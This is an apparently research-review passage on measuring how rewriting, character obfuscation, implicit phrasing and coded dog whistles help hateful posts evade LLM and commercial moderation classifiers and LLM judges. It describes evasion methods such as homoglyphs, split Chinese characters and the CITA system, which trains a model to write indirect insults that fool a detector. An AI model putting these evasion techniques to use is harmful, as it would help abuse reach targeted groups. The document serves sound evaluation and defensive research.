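Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 hateful posts, and someone then rewrites all 1,000. The rewriting removes the hatred from 100 of the 800 caught posts, and the detector labels those 100 normal. The other 700 are still hateful, and the detector now misses 140 of them. The 200 posts it missed before are also still hateful, and it misses them again.

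| Posts counted | Calculation | Failure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | (100 + 140 + 200) ÷ 1,000 | 44% | How often does the detector label a rewritten post normal? |
| Posts that are still hateful | (140 + 200) ÷ 900 | 38% | How much of the remaining hatred gets through? |
| Posts caught before and still hateful | 140 ÷ 700 | 20% | How often does rewriting save a post that the detector would have caught? |

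The 44% figure is the least useful because it counts 100 correct verdicts as failures. The 38% figure matters to a platform that expects people to write this way, since it describes what users would see. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measure, counting only texts that an independent judge has found toxic. However, the 38% figure overstates the effect of the rewriting, because the classifier would have missed 200 of the 340 posts anyway. The 20% figure isolates that effect. It is the flip rate among posts that kept their meaning. Without that restriction, the flip rate would be 240 of 800, or 30%.

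The change in missed detections also depends on which posts are included. The detector missed 20% of the 1,000 hateful posts before and 38% of the 900 that stayed hateful after, a rise of about 18 percentage points. Among those 900 posts alone, misses rose from 200 to 340, or about 16 points.

Unlike the flip rate, this measure also lets gains and losses cancel out. If the rewriting had also led the detector to catch 50 posts it previously missed, the rise would shrink to 10 points while the flip rate stayed at 20%. A platform may care more about the net change, but an author whose post is already getting through would want to know that rewriting it could backfire.

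### Other choices that change the result

The 20% figure is only as reliable as the judgment about which rewritten posts are still hateful. The person or model that rewrote the posts is a poor choice to make that judgment, because its goal was to fool the classifier. The result also depends on what annotators are asked. Wang and colleagues asked them to identify altered characters out of context, which shows that people can read the characters but not that a whole post still comes across as hateful.

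**How many tries the attacker gets.** If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A rewriting method that works on 5% of tries would get 64% of posts through within 20 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how badly repeated tries can distort a comparison between attacks on chatbots. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got one response. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to one of the same chatbots 50 times each, at a higher randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

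An LLM classifier may give different labels to the same text on different runs, so some labels would flip without any rewriting. Researchers could estimate how many by resubmitting the original posts as many times as they submit rewritten ones. Unlimited tries are also unrealistic on most platforms, because an author whose posts the platform keeps removing may lose the account before finding a version that gets through.

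Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a post as hateful. If rewriting lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the attack fails at a threshold of 0.5 and succeeds at 0.7. Röttger and colleagues used a threshold of 50% for Perspective. For SiftNinja, a second commercial service, they counted any level of hate above "no" as a flag, but SiftNinja still caught only 9% of HateCheck's hateful texts. A detector like that could have a very low flip rate simply because it catches so few posts.

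Attack success rates alone can't show which of two detectors is better, because a detector that flags every post would have a rate of zero and still be useless. A fairer comparison would set both detectors' thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms on normal posts, then attack both. Those normal posts should include some altered ones, because a detector can also learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of hatred.

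### Can people agree on the labels?

Annotators tend to agree less about which texts are hateful as the texts become more realistic. HateCheck's annotators scored 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. They labelled short, blunt sentences that the researchers had chosen to be clear. ToxiGen's annotators judged subtler statements and scored 0.46, with all three agreeing on only 55% of them.

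Agreement also fell during Vidgen and colleagues' project, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 and then 0.52 once annotators began modelling their texts on real hate sites. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers therefore have to choose between texts with firm labels that may not resemble real posts and realistic texts with disputed labels.

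### Can an LLM be the judge?

Checking thousands of rewritten posts by hand is slow and unpleasant, so many researchers ask an LLM whether each text is hateful. This raises a concern because they are using one LLM classifier to evaluate another.

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three small models with human labels on three collections of posts, two in English and one in Spanish, each labeled by three people. The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and they were allowed only a one-word answer. Agreement between pairs of human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.78 on the Spanish posts and about 0.5 on the English ones. Nemo's agreement with the human majority was between 0.30 and 0.34. The other two models were close to zero, about what guessing would give.

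A measure designed for subjective tasks gave higher but still modest scores, between 0.36 and 0.41. It compares the models as a group with the people as a group and allows for inconsistency within each.

These results probably understate what a good LLM judge can do in 2026. The models were small, the researchers had compressed them to save computing power, and the prompt contained no definition of hate speech. On HateXplain, one of the English collections, Nemo missed 620 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 7,175. Piot and colleagues counted HateXplain's "offensive" posts as not hateful, but the prompt did not include that distinction.

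The study also found that an LLM with poor individual labels can still rank detectors in roughly the right order. Piot and colleagues started with an imaginary perfect detector and made worse ones by reversing a growing share of its labels at random. They ranked these detectors twice, once against the human labels and once against each LLM's labels. For Nemo, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Llama's correlations were between 0.79 and 0.93. DeepSeek's was 0.89 on the Spanish posts but −0.75 on one English collection, where it ranked the detectors almost backwards.

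This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random errors make the task easy. Say the judge agrees with people on a share a of posts, and an imaginary detector has a share p of its labels reversed at random. The detector and the judge will then agree on

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − (2a − 1)p

of posts. If a is above one half, this falls steadily as p rises, so even a judge that is right 55% of the time will rank the detectors correctly given enough posts. Piot and colleagues used F1 instead of simple agreement, which changes the details but not the basic problem. Real detectors make systematic errors. They miss the same slang and stumble over the same quotations, and an LLM judge may well share those blind spots. It could then rate a detector highly for making the same mistakes as itself. Piot and colleagues sensibly recommend checking the ranking against human labels on the data in question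 before relying on it.

An evaluation can rank detectors correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. Scoring the imaginary detectors against Llama's labels gave F1 scores that were off by about 0.35 on average.

Testing for manipulation is even harder, because the judge has to read texts altered to confuse a model. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of chatbot answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared LLM judges with human labels on chatbot answers obtained through attacks, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. They also overstated the attacks' success. Judges probably have similar difficulty with manipulated hate speech, but the figures may not apply there because both studies concern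 harmful chatbot answers.

A judge's mistakes can push the result in either direction. In the earlier example, the detector now misses 140 of the 700 posts that it caught before and that stayed hateful, a flip rate of 20%. A judge that labels posts hateful too readily might count 50 of the 100 harmless rewrites as still hateful, which would raise the flip rate to 190 of 750, or 25%. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that this was its judge's most common kind of error. But if the rewriting fools the judge along with the detector, the judge might label 70 of the 140 missed posts harmless. Those posts would drop out of the count, lowering the flip rate to 70 of 630, or 11%, and making the attack look weaker than it is.

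A judge with high overall accuracy can still produce misleading attack success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The researchers recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, which requires people to label a sample from every condition.

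Agreement between several LLM judges, whether high or low, does not show that their labels are right, so it cannot replace that sample. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that LLMs tend to agree with each other more than people do, and that relying on them can erase disagreements that matter for a contested idea like hate speech. Piot and colleagues' three models, however, agreed with each other less than the human annotators did.

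## Do altered spellings and look-alike characters still work?

Obfuscation means changing how a text is written, such as its spelling or characters, without changing its meaning. It takes little skill, and people can usually still read the result. Obfuscation still works on LLM classifiers, but how well depends heavily on the model. In a September 2026 test of 12 models, one set of alterations reversed about one in twelve of the most resistant model's correct classifications and more than half of the least resistant model's.

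### From a familiar word to unfamiliar pieces

Suppose "mudwit" is a common insult. A person would recognise "mudwti" at once, but an LLM receives tokens, not letters. Whether a string becomes a token depends mostly on how often it appeared in the text that developers used to build the vocabulary. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. "Mudwit" would probably become a single token, but the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, would break "mudwti" into several, perhaps "m", "ud" and "wti".

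The model then uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector for "mudwit" reflects the insulting sentences the word appeared in, but the vectors for "m", "ud" and "wti" reflect all the unrelated words that contain those pieces, so the model has to infer the insult from their combination and the context.

People alter words in four main ways:

- Misspellings swap, drop or add letters or spaces, or put digits in place of letters.
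- Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, have nearly the same shape as the originals but a different number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", but to a tokeniser it is a different character. *Data interference* (2025) notes that homoglyphs can disrupt hate speech detection.
- Sound-alikes replace a word with one pronounced the same or nearly the same, such as "mudwhit". They are especially common in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), which collected examples from real users, argues that near matches are harder for models than exact ones because the model has to guess which sound the writer meant.
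- Emoji can stand in for a word or part of one, as when a picture of mud replaces the first half of "mudwit".

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, isolated the tokeniser's part in these failures. They trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenisers, then asked them easy questions, such as the capital of France, in normal and altered form. They measured the damage as

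relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before.

In tests of small models answering trivia questions, typos, look-alikes and similar noise in English caused an average drop of 15%. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, caused a drop of 53%, but one tokeniser limited this to 11% by converting them to plain letters before splitting the text. Larger models were only slightly more robust. With the same tokeniser, models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%. These percentages do not carry over to moderation, but the order of difficulty might.

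### Why splitting a word does not always hide it

Many models can still work with input that is broken into fragments, so broken words are not the whole problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single-character tokens. Across four tests, Gemma-2-9B lost between 3.5 and 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 2.3 and 9.1. Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 points on every test.

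The researchers then looked for whole words inside the models. At each layer, they compared the model's internal state at every character with the vectors of the tokens in its vocabulary. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position:

recovery score = distinct original tokens recovered ÷ distinct original tokens in the text.

Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens at its best layer. To check that the model was using these rebuilt words, the researchers subtracted the part of its internal state that pointed towards each one. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards but barely changed when they started later, which suggests that the model rebuilds words early and then uses them. The share of tokens recovered does not fully explain accuracy, however, since Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less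 accuracy.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found similar robustness in Chinese, where splitting text into single characters reduced a Qwen model's performance by only about 3% on each of two tests. In both studies, though, the model still received all the right characters in the right order. A misspelling or look-alike character removes some of that information and also breaks up the word. Fragmentation is therefore only part of the explanation, and a model that handles split words well may still fail on altered ones.

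### Results on hate speech in English and Polish

Older trained classifiers can be very sensitive to missing letters. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in 3,000 tweets cut a RoBERTa detector's F1 score by 21 points, to 76%, though some of the tweets may have become hard for people to read too. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a small Polish classifier on text with typos, look-alike characters and digits in place of letters. Undoing such alterations before classification still cut the number of flipped verdicts by two-thirds, so the classifier was apparently still sensitive to them after this training.

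LLMs also miss hate speech with altered spellings. Melis and colleagues found that Mistral misclassified between 20% and 29% of the respelled hateful texts in the English HateCheck, depending on whether and how the prompt defined hate speech. The error rate was highest when the definition included exceptions, such as statements that are offensive but not hateful. Llama 3 had the best overall score on HateCheck, but it often flagged normal texts, and it misclassified nearly 94% of statements that quote hate speech to condemn it. A model that flags so readily will catch many misspelled insults whether or not it recognizes the words.

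Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, compared thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and general LLMs. When harmful texts were altered with three conventional methods, the share that got through ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%. These evasion rates count every harmful text that a system failed to flag, including those it would have missed unaltered. ShieldGemma 9B, for example, missed 46% of the unaltered hateful texts. Its evasion rate with conventional alterations was about 38% across all kinds of harm, so the alterations may have added little or nothing. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest evasion rate, missed 8% of unaltered insults. The study's main finding is that text-only systems miss meaning that people can read from how a text looks.

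### The first broad test on Chinese

Most of the detailed evidence on LLMs concerns Chinese, which offers more ways to disguise a word than English does. Writers can split a character into its components, replace it with one that looks or sounds similar, or spell out its pronunciation in Latin letters. Kang and colleagues applied some of these techniques to insults that were already implicit. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) catalogues comparable techniques in Korean.

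*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs that are now out of date on CNTP, a dataset of 20,087 altered texts made from 2,533 toxic sentences. An LLM picked out the toxic words, and software altered them in eight ways, changing on average fewer than 30% of the characters in a sentence. Four native speakers then checked the results, and the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3 out of 5 for readability.

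With instructions in Chinese, OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of the original toxic sentences and an average of 70.1% of the altered ones. Sound-alikes lowered its detection rate the most, to 49%, even though the annotators gave them an above-average readability score of 4.2. The models' explanations sometimes show what went wrong, as when a pair of emoji replaced an insult in one post and GPT-4o interpreted them as patience and joy.

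Some alterations raised GPT-4o's detection rate. With Chinese instructions, it caught 81% of the original sentences, but 94% when the toxic words were in traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and 89% when they were spelled out in full in Latin letters. With English instructions, both gains disappeared, and its average detection rate on altered texts fell from 73% to 44%. The language of the prompt therefore affected GPT-4o's detection rate more than many of the alterations did.

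The researchers altered only the toxic sentences in CNTP, so a model that flagged all strange writing would have scored perfectly on the altered texts. The dataset also can't show whether a model failed because the decisive word had changed or because the sentence as a whole looked odd.

### SinoGlyphBench

Wang and colleagues designed SinoGlyphBench, released in September 2026, to fill both gaps. They used 980 Chinese texts from three existing datasets, one of which was CNTP, and prepared them as follows:

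1. They labelled each text as hostile to a group, abusive towards an individual, benign, or too dependent on context to judge. The hostile and abusive texts counted as harmful.
2. They marked the decisive words, which they call semantic anchors. These are the shortest stretches of text that support the label, such as an insult or the name of the group it targets.
3. They made copies with only the decisive words altered, only the rest altered, or both. In some copies they split characters into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") became 力口. In others they replaced those parts with similar shapes from other scripts, such as Japanese.
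4. They gave each model the original and the altered copy under the same conditions. The model had to transcribe the text, reconstruct the intended message, summarise its meaning and choose a label.

The 12 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Ten of them also received the texts as images. In total, the tests produced 176,916 pairs of verdicts, each with one verdict on the original and one on its altered copy.

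Missed detections rose by 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.3) and false alarms by 4.7 (3.4 to 6.1). Of the verdicts that had been correct on the originals, 75.7% stayed correct. The models had labelled only about half of the originals correctly, so the verdicts that became wrong lowered accuracy on the four labels by about 12 points. Other verdicts changed from wrong to right and restored about 7 points, leaving a net drop of 5 points.

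Because verdicts changed in both directions, not every lost verdict can be blamed on the altered text being harder to understand. Some verdicts were probably close calls that any small change could have tipped. The labels were also uncertain. Two annotators independently checked all 980 texts, and their Cohen's kappa was just 0.333 before the team settled their disagreements. However, some of the "originals" already contained sound-alikes or other tricks from the source datasets, so the comparison may understate the effect of altering a clean text.

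**Could people still read the characters?** Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original 99.13% of the time. They were right every time for shapes borrowed from other scripts and 99.08% of the time for split characters. Those percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 characters used other scripts, so the evidence is much stronger for split characters. The check also covered only single characters, not whole posts.

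The models kept 77.3% of their correct verdicts when only the decisive words changed, 81.6% when only the surrounding words changed, and 68.3% when both changed. Changing both also raised missed detections by 12.5 points. Changing the decisive words did more harm than changing the surrounding ones, and the difference barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for how many characters had changed. But the models still lost more than 18% of their correct verdicts when only the surrounding words changed, even though the insult itself was intact. A classifier that only looked for insults would have lost far fewer of its correct verdicts on harmful texts.

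The comparison between text and images supports the explanation based on tokens. On a balanced subset of 157 examples, models that received text kept 83.6% of their correct verdicts when characters were split and 76.2% when characters were replaced with look-alikes from other scripts. When the models received images, they kept 78.1% and 80.7%. Look-alikes have the wrong character codes but look right, so they should do more damage in text than in images. Images did not solve the problem in general, because they made split characters harder for the models to handle.

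In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the text might be deliberately obfuscated and a list of the usual methods. On the same subset, this raised the average survival rate from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for borrowed shapes. Some individual gains were larger. With every available character replaced by borrowed shapes, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7% of its correct verdicts without the warning and 76.8% with it. For two Intern models, adding examples of altered characters helped less than the general warning alone.

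The models wrote out what they saw and what they thought it meant, so the researchers could find the first step that went wrong. In 24.8% of the altered cases, the model's transcription did not match the text it had been given. In another 12%, the transcription was close enough but the model reconstructed the wrong message. In 32.8%, both steps were acceptable but the model still chose the wrong label. When the researchers varied how close a match they required, transcription errors ranged from 17% to 34% and labeling errors from 27% to 39%.

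The models also mislabelled about half of the original posts, so alteration does not account for all the labelling errors. The model got every step right in 30.4% of cases but chose the right label in about 45%, so roughly a third of its correct labels came with a faulty transcription or reconstruction. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood an altered post.

The models differed widely. The table shows results for the balanced subset, given as text without a warning, with both the decisive words and the other words altered.

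| Model | Correct verdicts that survived split characters | Correct verdicts that survived shapes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

Each percentage comes from only about 90 to 110 verdicts, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest is far too large to be chance. Gemini's results suggest that a model can process text as tokens and still handle most of these alterations. SinoGlyphBench did not systematically test sound-alikes or emoji, so the results do not show how Gemini would handle those.

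### Do models treat odd writing as a warning sign?

GPT-4o's higher detection rate on traditional characters disappeared when the instructions were in English. Models may flag a text partly because it looks disguised, since a few traditional characters stand out in a sentence of simplified ones, but this result suggests that they don't do so consistently.

A small amount of training can make a model flag much more text. Yang, Cui and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples from CNTP. Its detection rates on three kinds of altered text rose from between 51% and 73% to at least 95%, but its false alarm rate on normal texts rose from under 3% to over 30%. Native speakers found that it often misinterpreted the altered texts it flagged. The model seems to have learned to flag more text of every kind, not just text with odd spelling.

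Putting ten examples of each kind of alteration in the prompt, without any training, looked much safer. GPT-4o-mini's detection rates rose to between 87% and 92%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.7% to 4%. But the researchers had not altered the normal texts in this test, so a model that had learned to treat strange writing as toxic would have raised few extra false alarms.

SinoGlyphBench offers a better test because it includes altered benign texts, on which false alarms rose by 5.6 points. Across all texts that did not count as harmful, false alarms rose by 5.1 points when only the decisive words were altered and by 4.8 when only the other words were. These similar increases fit the idea that odd writing itself makes a model more likely to flag a text. But the overall average implies a rise of only about 4 points when both kinds of words were altered, and if odd writing alone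 were responsible, those texts should have had the largest increase. Misreading could also explain the false alarms, because a model that reconstructs the wrong message may find an insult that was never there. The evidence suggests that some models sometimes treat odd writing as a sign of harm, but it does not establish how often.

Some developers might want that behaviour. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for chatbots that measures the average number of characters per token and blocks text with an unusually low average. This makes some sense for requests disguised with a cipher, since few people send those by accident. But ordinary posts can also look unusual, because people type Turkish on English keyboards, leave out accents and mix scripts. Wang and colleagues tell the models in their warning that obfuscation is not itself a violation, and they advise platforms against blocking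 text just because it looks unusual. Even deliberate disguise can be harmless. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studied Chinese online reviews in which customers used sound-alikes and altered characters to hide their complaints from automated detection. A filter that treated disguise as a sign of hatred could remove such reviews.

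## What happens when hatred is implied instead of stated?

Implicit hate is hostility towards a group that a writer conveys through hints, stereotypes, irony or coded words instead of open insult. A model that works out that "mudwti" is a misspelling of "mudwit" has found the insult, but implicit hate contains no such word to find. For example, someone might post, "Another bike gone from our street. The new neighbours must be settling in." Every word is ordinary and correctly spelled. To see the hostility, a reader has to know that the new neighbours are Valdorian and that some people stereotype Valdorians as thieves, and the post mentions neither fact.

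Recognising hatred in real posts can require background knowledge. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) describes a video that a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD party shared in February. The video included a question about whether "an Austrian painter" was right about elites drinking children's blood, and an emoji accompanied the word "elite". To recognise the antisemitism, a reader must know that the painter is Hitler, that the blood story is a centuries-old lie about Jews, and what the emoji stands for.

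LLMs' training data probably contained all of these facts, but the models often fail to apply them. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) compared several ways of prompting a model to find implicit hate against six groups. With these prompts, the model caught only 42% to 59% of the hateful texts. The paper's multi-agent system caught 75%, and its errors included stereotypes that take social and political knowledge to interpret. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), LLMs missed an average of 80% of the Bengali posts that people had labelled hateful. There were only 46 such posts, and the models also tended to fall back on default labels such as "no" and "neutral" in other tasks, so they may have recognised more of the hate than they labelled.

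Pleasant words can also cause a model to miss hate speech. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) examined its own detector's mistakes and found one post in which the Chinese word for a promotion at work helped to hide a sexist insult. In another, the words "enjoy" and "facilities" apparently led the model to interpret the post as harmless and miss a hostile reference to the persecution of a minority.

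### Training a model to insult people indirectly

Kang and colleagues tested the shift from open to indirect hostility with a system called CITA (Chinese Implicit Toxicity Attack). They give the mild example "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain," which implies that the man is stupid instead of saying so. CITA covers both hate speech and other toxic language, and this example is the latter because it targets one person.

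The system has three stages:

1. The researchers took toxic posts from five public Chinese datasets and had GPT-4o-mini invent a discussion that each post could have been replying to. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 12,242 of these pairs, so that it learned to write toxic replies.
2. They trained it further with rewards. A reply scored well if GPT-4o-mini labelled it safe, and also if it stayed hostile while sounding natural and indirect.
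3. Four smaller models respelled the indirect replies using sound-alikes, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji.

The model then replied to 1,361 discussions not seen in training. An independent judge removed the harmless replies, which left 725 from the first stage and 1,055 from the second. This filter matters because the easiest way for a model to get a "safe" label is to write something safe. When the researchers rewarded a model only for fooling GPT-4o-mini, just 9.6% of its replies were toxic.

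Seven detectors classified the remaining texts. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts each missed, beside its average miss rate on the toxic posts in the five public datasets.

| Detector | Public datasets | Toxic replies | Indirect replies | Indirect and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 81 | 84 | 90 | 92 |
| Baidu moderation service | 83 | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
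| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 56 | 67 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 55 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 33 | 45 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 34 | 42 | 42 |
| Average | 54.4 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 69.5 |

Training for indirectness raised the average by about 9 percentage points, and respelling added only 1 more. Kang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to indirectness, but the comparison is biased in its favour, so it doesn't show that hints fool detectors far better than odd spelling does.

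First, indirectness explains only part of the 9 points. The researchers also trained a version without the reward for fooling GPT-4o-mini and tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen. Those three detectors missed an average of 47.9% of the first-stage replies, 53.1% of replies trained only to be hostile, natural and indirect, and 59.1% of replies trained with both rewards. So more than half of the increase came from training against a detector. Human annotators rated the two sets of indirect replies almost equally implicit, at 3.9 and 4.0 out of 5, which suggests that this training taught the model something other than greater subtlety.

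The detectors were already missing 68% of the texts before respelling, so respelling had less room to raise the miss rate. Nobody tested it on the open insults. Its average effect was small but varied with the method. Sound-alikes raised misses on the same three detectors by about 5 percentage points, while emoji barely changed them. When an untrained model did the respelling, misses fell from 59% to 45%. Kang and colleagues suggest that this model sometimes altered the harmful intent. But removing an insult should lead detectors to label more texts safe, so the model may instead have made some insults more obvious or the texts more suspicious.

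Sarcasm was especially hard to detect. GPT-5.4 missed 83% of the model-generated indirect replies based on sarcastic posts, compared with 51% of those based on direct attacks. Larger models did not reliably perform better. Among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the 14-billion version missed the most.

### Missed hostility or a different definition?

The table's first column shows that the seven detectors missed between 52% and 60% of the toxic posts in each public dataset, even though no one had trained a model to fool them. They missed 59.5% of the first-stage replies, which is no more than they missed in the hardest public dataset. An attack therefore doesn't explain most of CITA's failure rate.

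Some apparent failures to detect implied hatred may not be failures. One of CITA's sample replies says that a man in a comment thread is not discussing the issue, only showing everyone what pointless speech looks like. That is rude, but many platforms would allow it. Another reply, to a question about whether women graduates in China face hiring discrimination, says that an employer took only the prettiest female student. Kang and colleagues present this as implicit bias against women, but a complaint about such bias is at least as plausible a reading. *SoftHateBench* (2026) uses the term "policy-compliant hostility" for hostile text that stays within a platform's written rules. A classifier that labels such text normal is applying the policy correctly.

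The detectors also received only the reply, while annotators rated how harmful it was after reading the discussion it answered. A classification prompt in the paper, written for a detector that a later section covers, instructs the model to label text safe if its meaning is unclear. If the seven detectors had similar instructions, they would have been right to label as safe many hints that only make sense in context.

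Earlier results on CNTP, one of the five datasets, also suggest that instructions or standards differed. GPT-5.4 caught only about 42% of the toxic CNTP texts in this study. In the 2025 study by Yang, Cui and colleagues, the older GPT-4o caught most of the toxic texts when instructed in Chinese, but fewer than half of the altered ones when instructed in English. The two studies may have used different samples, but GPT-5.4 is unlikely to understand Chinese insults so much less well than GPT-4o.

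Kang and colleagues trained copies of the same model on five toxicity datasets, one dataset per copy, and tested each copy on all five. The copy trained on COLD scored 94% on COLD's own test posts but 51% on CNTP's, where a detector that flagged everything would have scored 67%. Differences in subject and vocabulary, such as one dataset's focus on sexism, probably explain much of this poor transfer. A copy trained on a mixture of all five datasets averaged 91%, which a single model could hardly do if the datasets' labels badly contradicted each other about what is toxic, unless it had learned to recognise each dataset by its style.

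The study can't precisely separate misunderstanding from disagreement, partly because it reports no false alarm rates for the seven detectors. DeepSeek-R1 may understand indirect insults better than Gemini, or it may just flag more of everything. The increase between stages is better evidence of a real weakness than the overall rates, because annotators did not find the indirect replies less harmful than the first-stage ones.

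### Words with a second meaning

Hints usually rely on stereotypes that most readers know. A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent to the public but has a second, often hostile meaning for people who know the code. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually refers to a bean but is also used by some people to mock liberal men as weak and effeminate.

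Researchers tested four LLMs on 100 texts. Fifty contained a dog whistle, and 25 of the others used a similar word innocently. The models had to decide whether each text contained a dog whistle, find it and define it. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was right 85% of the time about whether there was a dog whistle, but it found the right words only 60% of the time and defined them correctly 55% of the time. Google's Gemini did better at finding them (70%) and defining them (67%). Sometimes a model correctly said that a dog whistle was present but pointed to some other provocative phrase, so its correct label was partly luck.

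The study's 62 crowd workers did worse than every model, scoring 67%, 49% and 47% on the three tasks, even though they could choose from lists of possible answers. A dog whistle works as long as its intended audience understands it, so a platform cannot count on its reviewers or users to report those a classifier misses.

The models did much better when the prompt explained the hidden meaning. Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a term, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used that meaning. They kept only answers that stayed the same over repeated runs. On a small test, 96% of the sentences GPT-4 picked did use the hidden meaning, though it missed others. They used this method to collect 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles from Reddit and the US Congress. When they checked 400 of these by hand, 85% matched the listed meaning. In some of the rest,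 the term's meaning was shifting. For example, "terrorist", listed as a dog whistle against Muslims, sometimes referred to liberals. Most of the other errors were texts that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a speech in Congress warning that the war on terror could become a war on Islam.

*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much context helps an LLM define slang from two extremist forums. One was a forum for incels, a misogynistic community of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Llama 3.3 defined the incel terms correctly 45% of the time when given only the word, and 90% of the time when also given detailed instructions and ten posts that used it. For terms from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ten posts raised accuracy to only 74%, probably because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is hard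 to guess from context. A classifier usually receives one post at a time, and a single example helped only a little with the incel terms.

When the task was to decide whether a word belonged to a group's slang at all, adding example posts led most models to find more of the real terms but also to flag more ordinary words as slang, perhaps because the prompt named the forum the posts came from. De Kock and colleagues also point out that developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models won't reproduce it, which may leave a model less able to recognise extremist language.

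### Finding codes before they are in a glossary

Most of this research depends on lists of known dog whistles. Kruk and colleagues started from a glossary of about 340 terms compiled for *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023). *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) used the same glossary for a harder test. Software received a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had to find the rest.

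Existing methods look for words used in similar ways. None scored above 6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of dog whistles found with the share of suggestions that were correct, and gives more weight to the second. The researchers' own method looks for posts similar to those with known dog whistles, then has a language model or keyword software extract candidates. It scored 23 on Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, but less than 5 on a sample of tweets in which most posts had none. On those tweets, one small Llama model found 60% of the dog whistles, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its suggestions were correct, so human reviewers would have to discard about a hundred ordinary expressions for each dog whistle.

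The software found none of the emoji codes and struggled with recent terms and with phrases that are usually innocent, such as "Federal Reserve". Larger models would probably do better than the ones in this study, which had at most 13 billion parameters. But some of the older terms may have been in the tested models' training data, so their scores could overstate how well they would find new terms.

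New codes keep appearing, and some spread well beyond the groups that invented them. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an extremism research group, tracked this spread in posts from more than 15 platforms. Openly abusive words tended to stay where they began. For example, nearly three-quarters of the uses of one family of antisemitic slurs were on the forum 4chan. But a word that mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust circulated quietly for years, then surged on X after October 2023.

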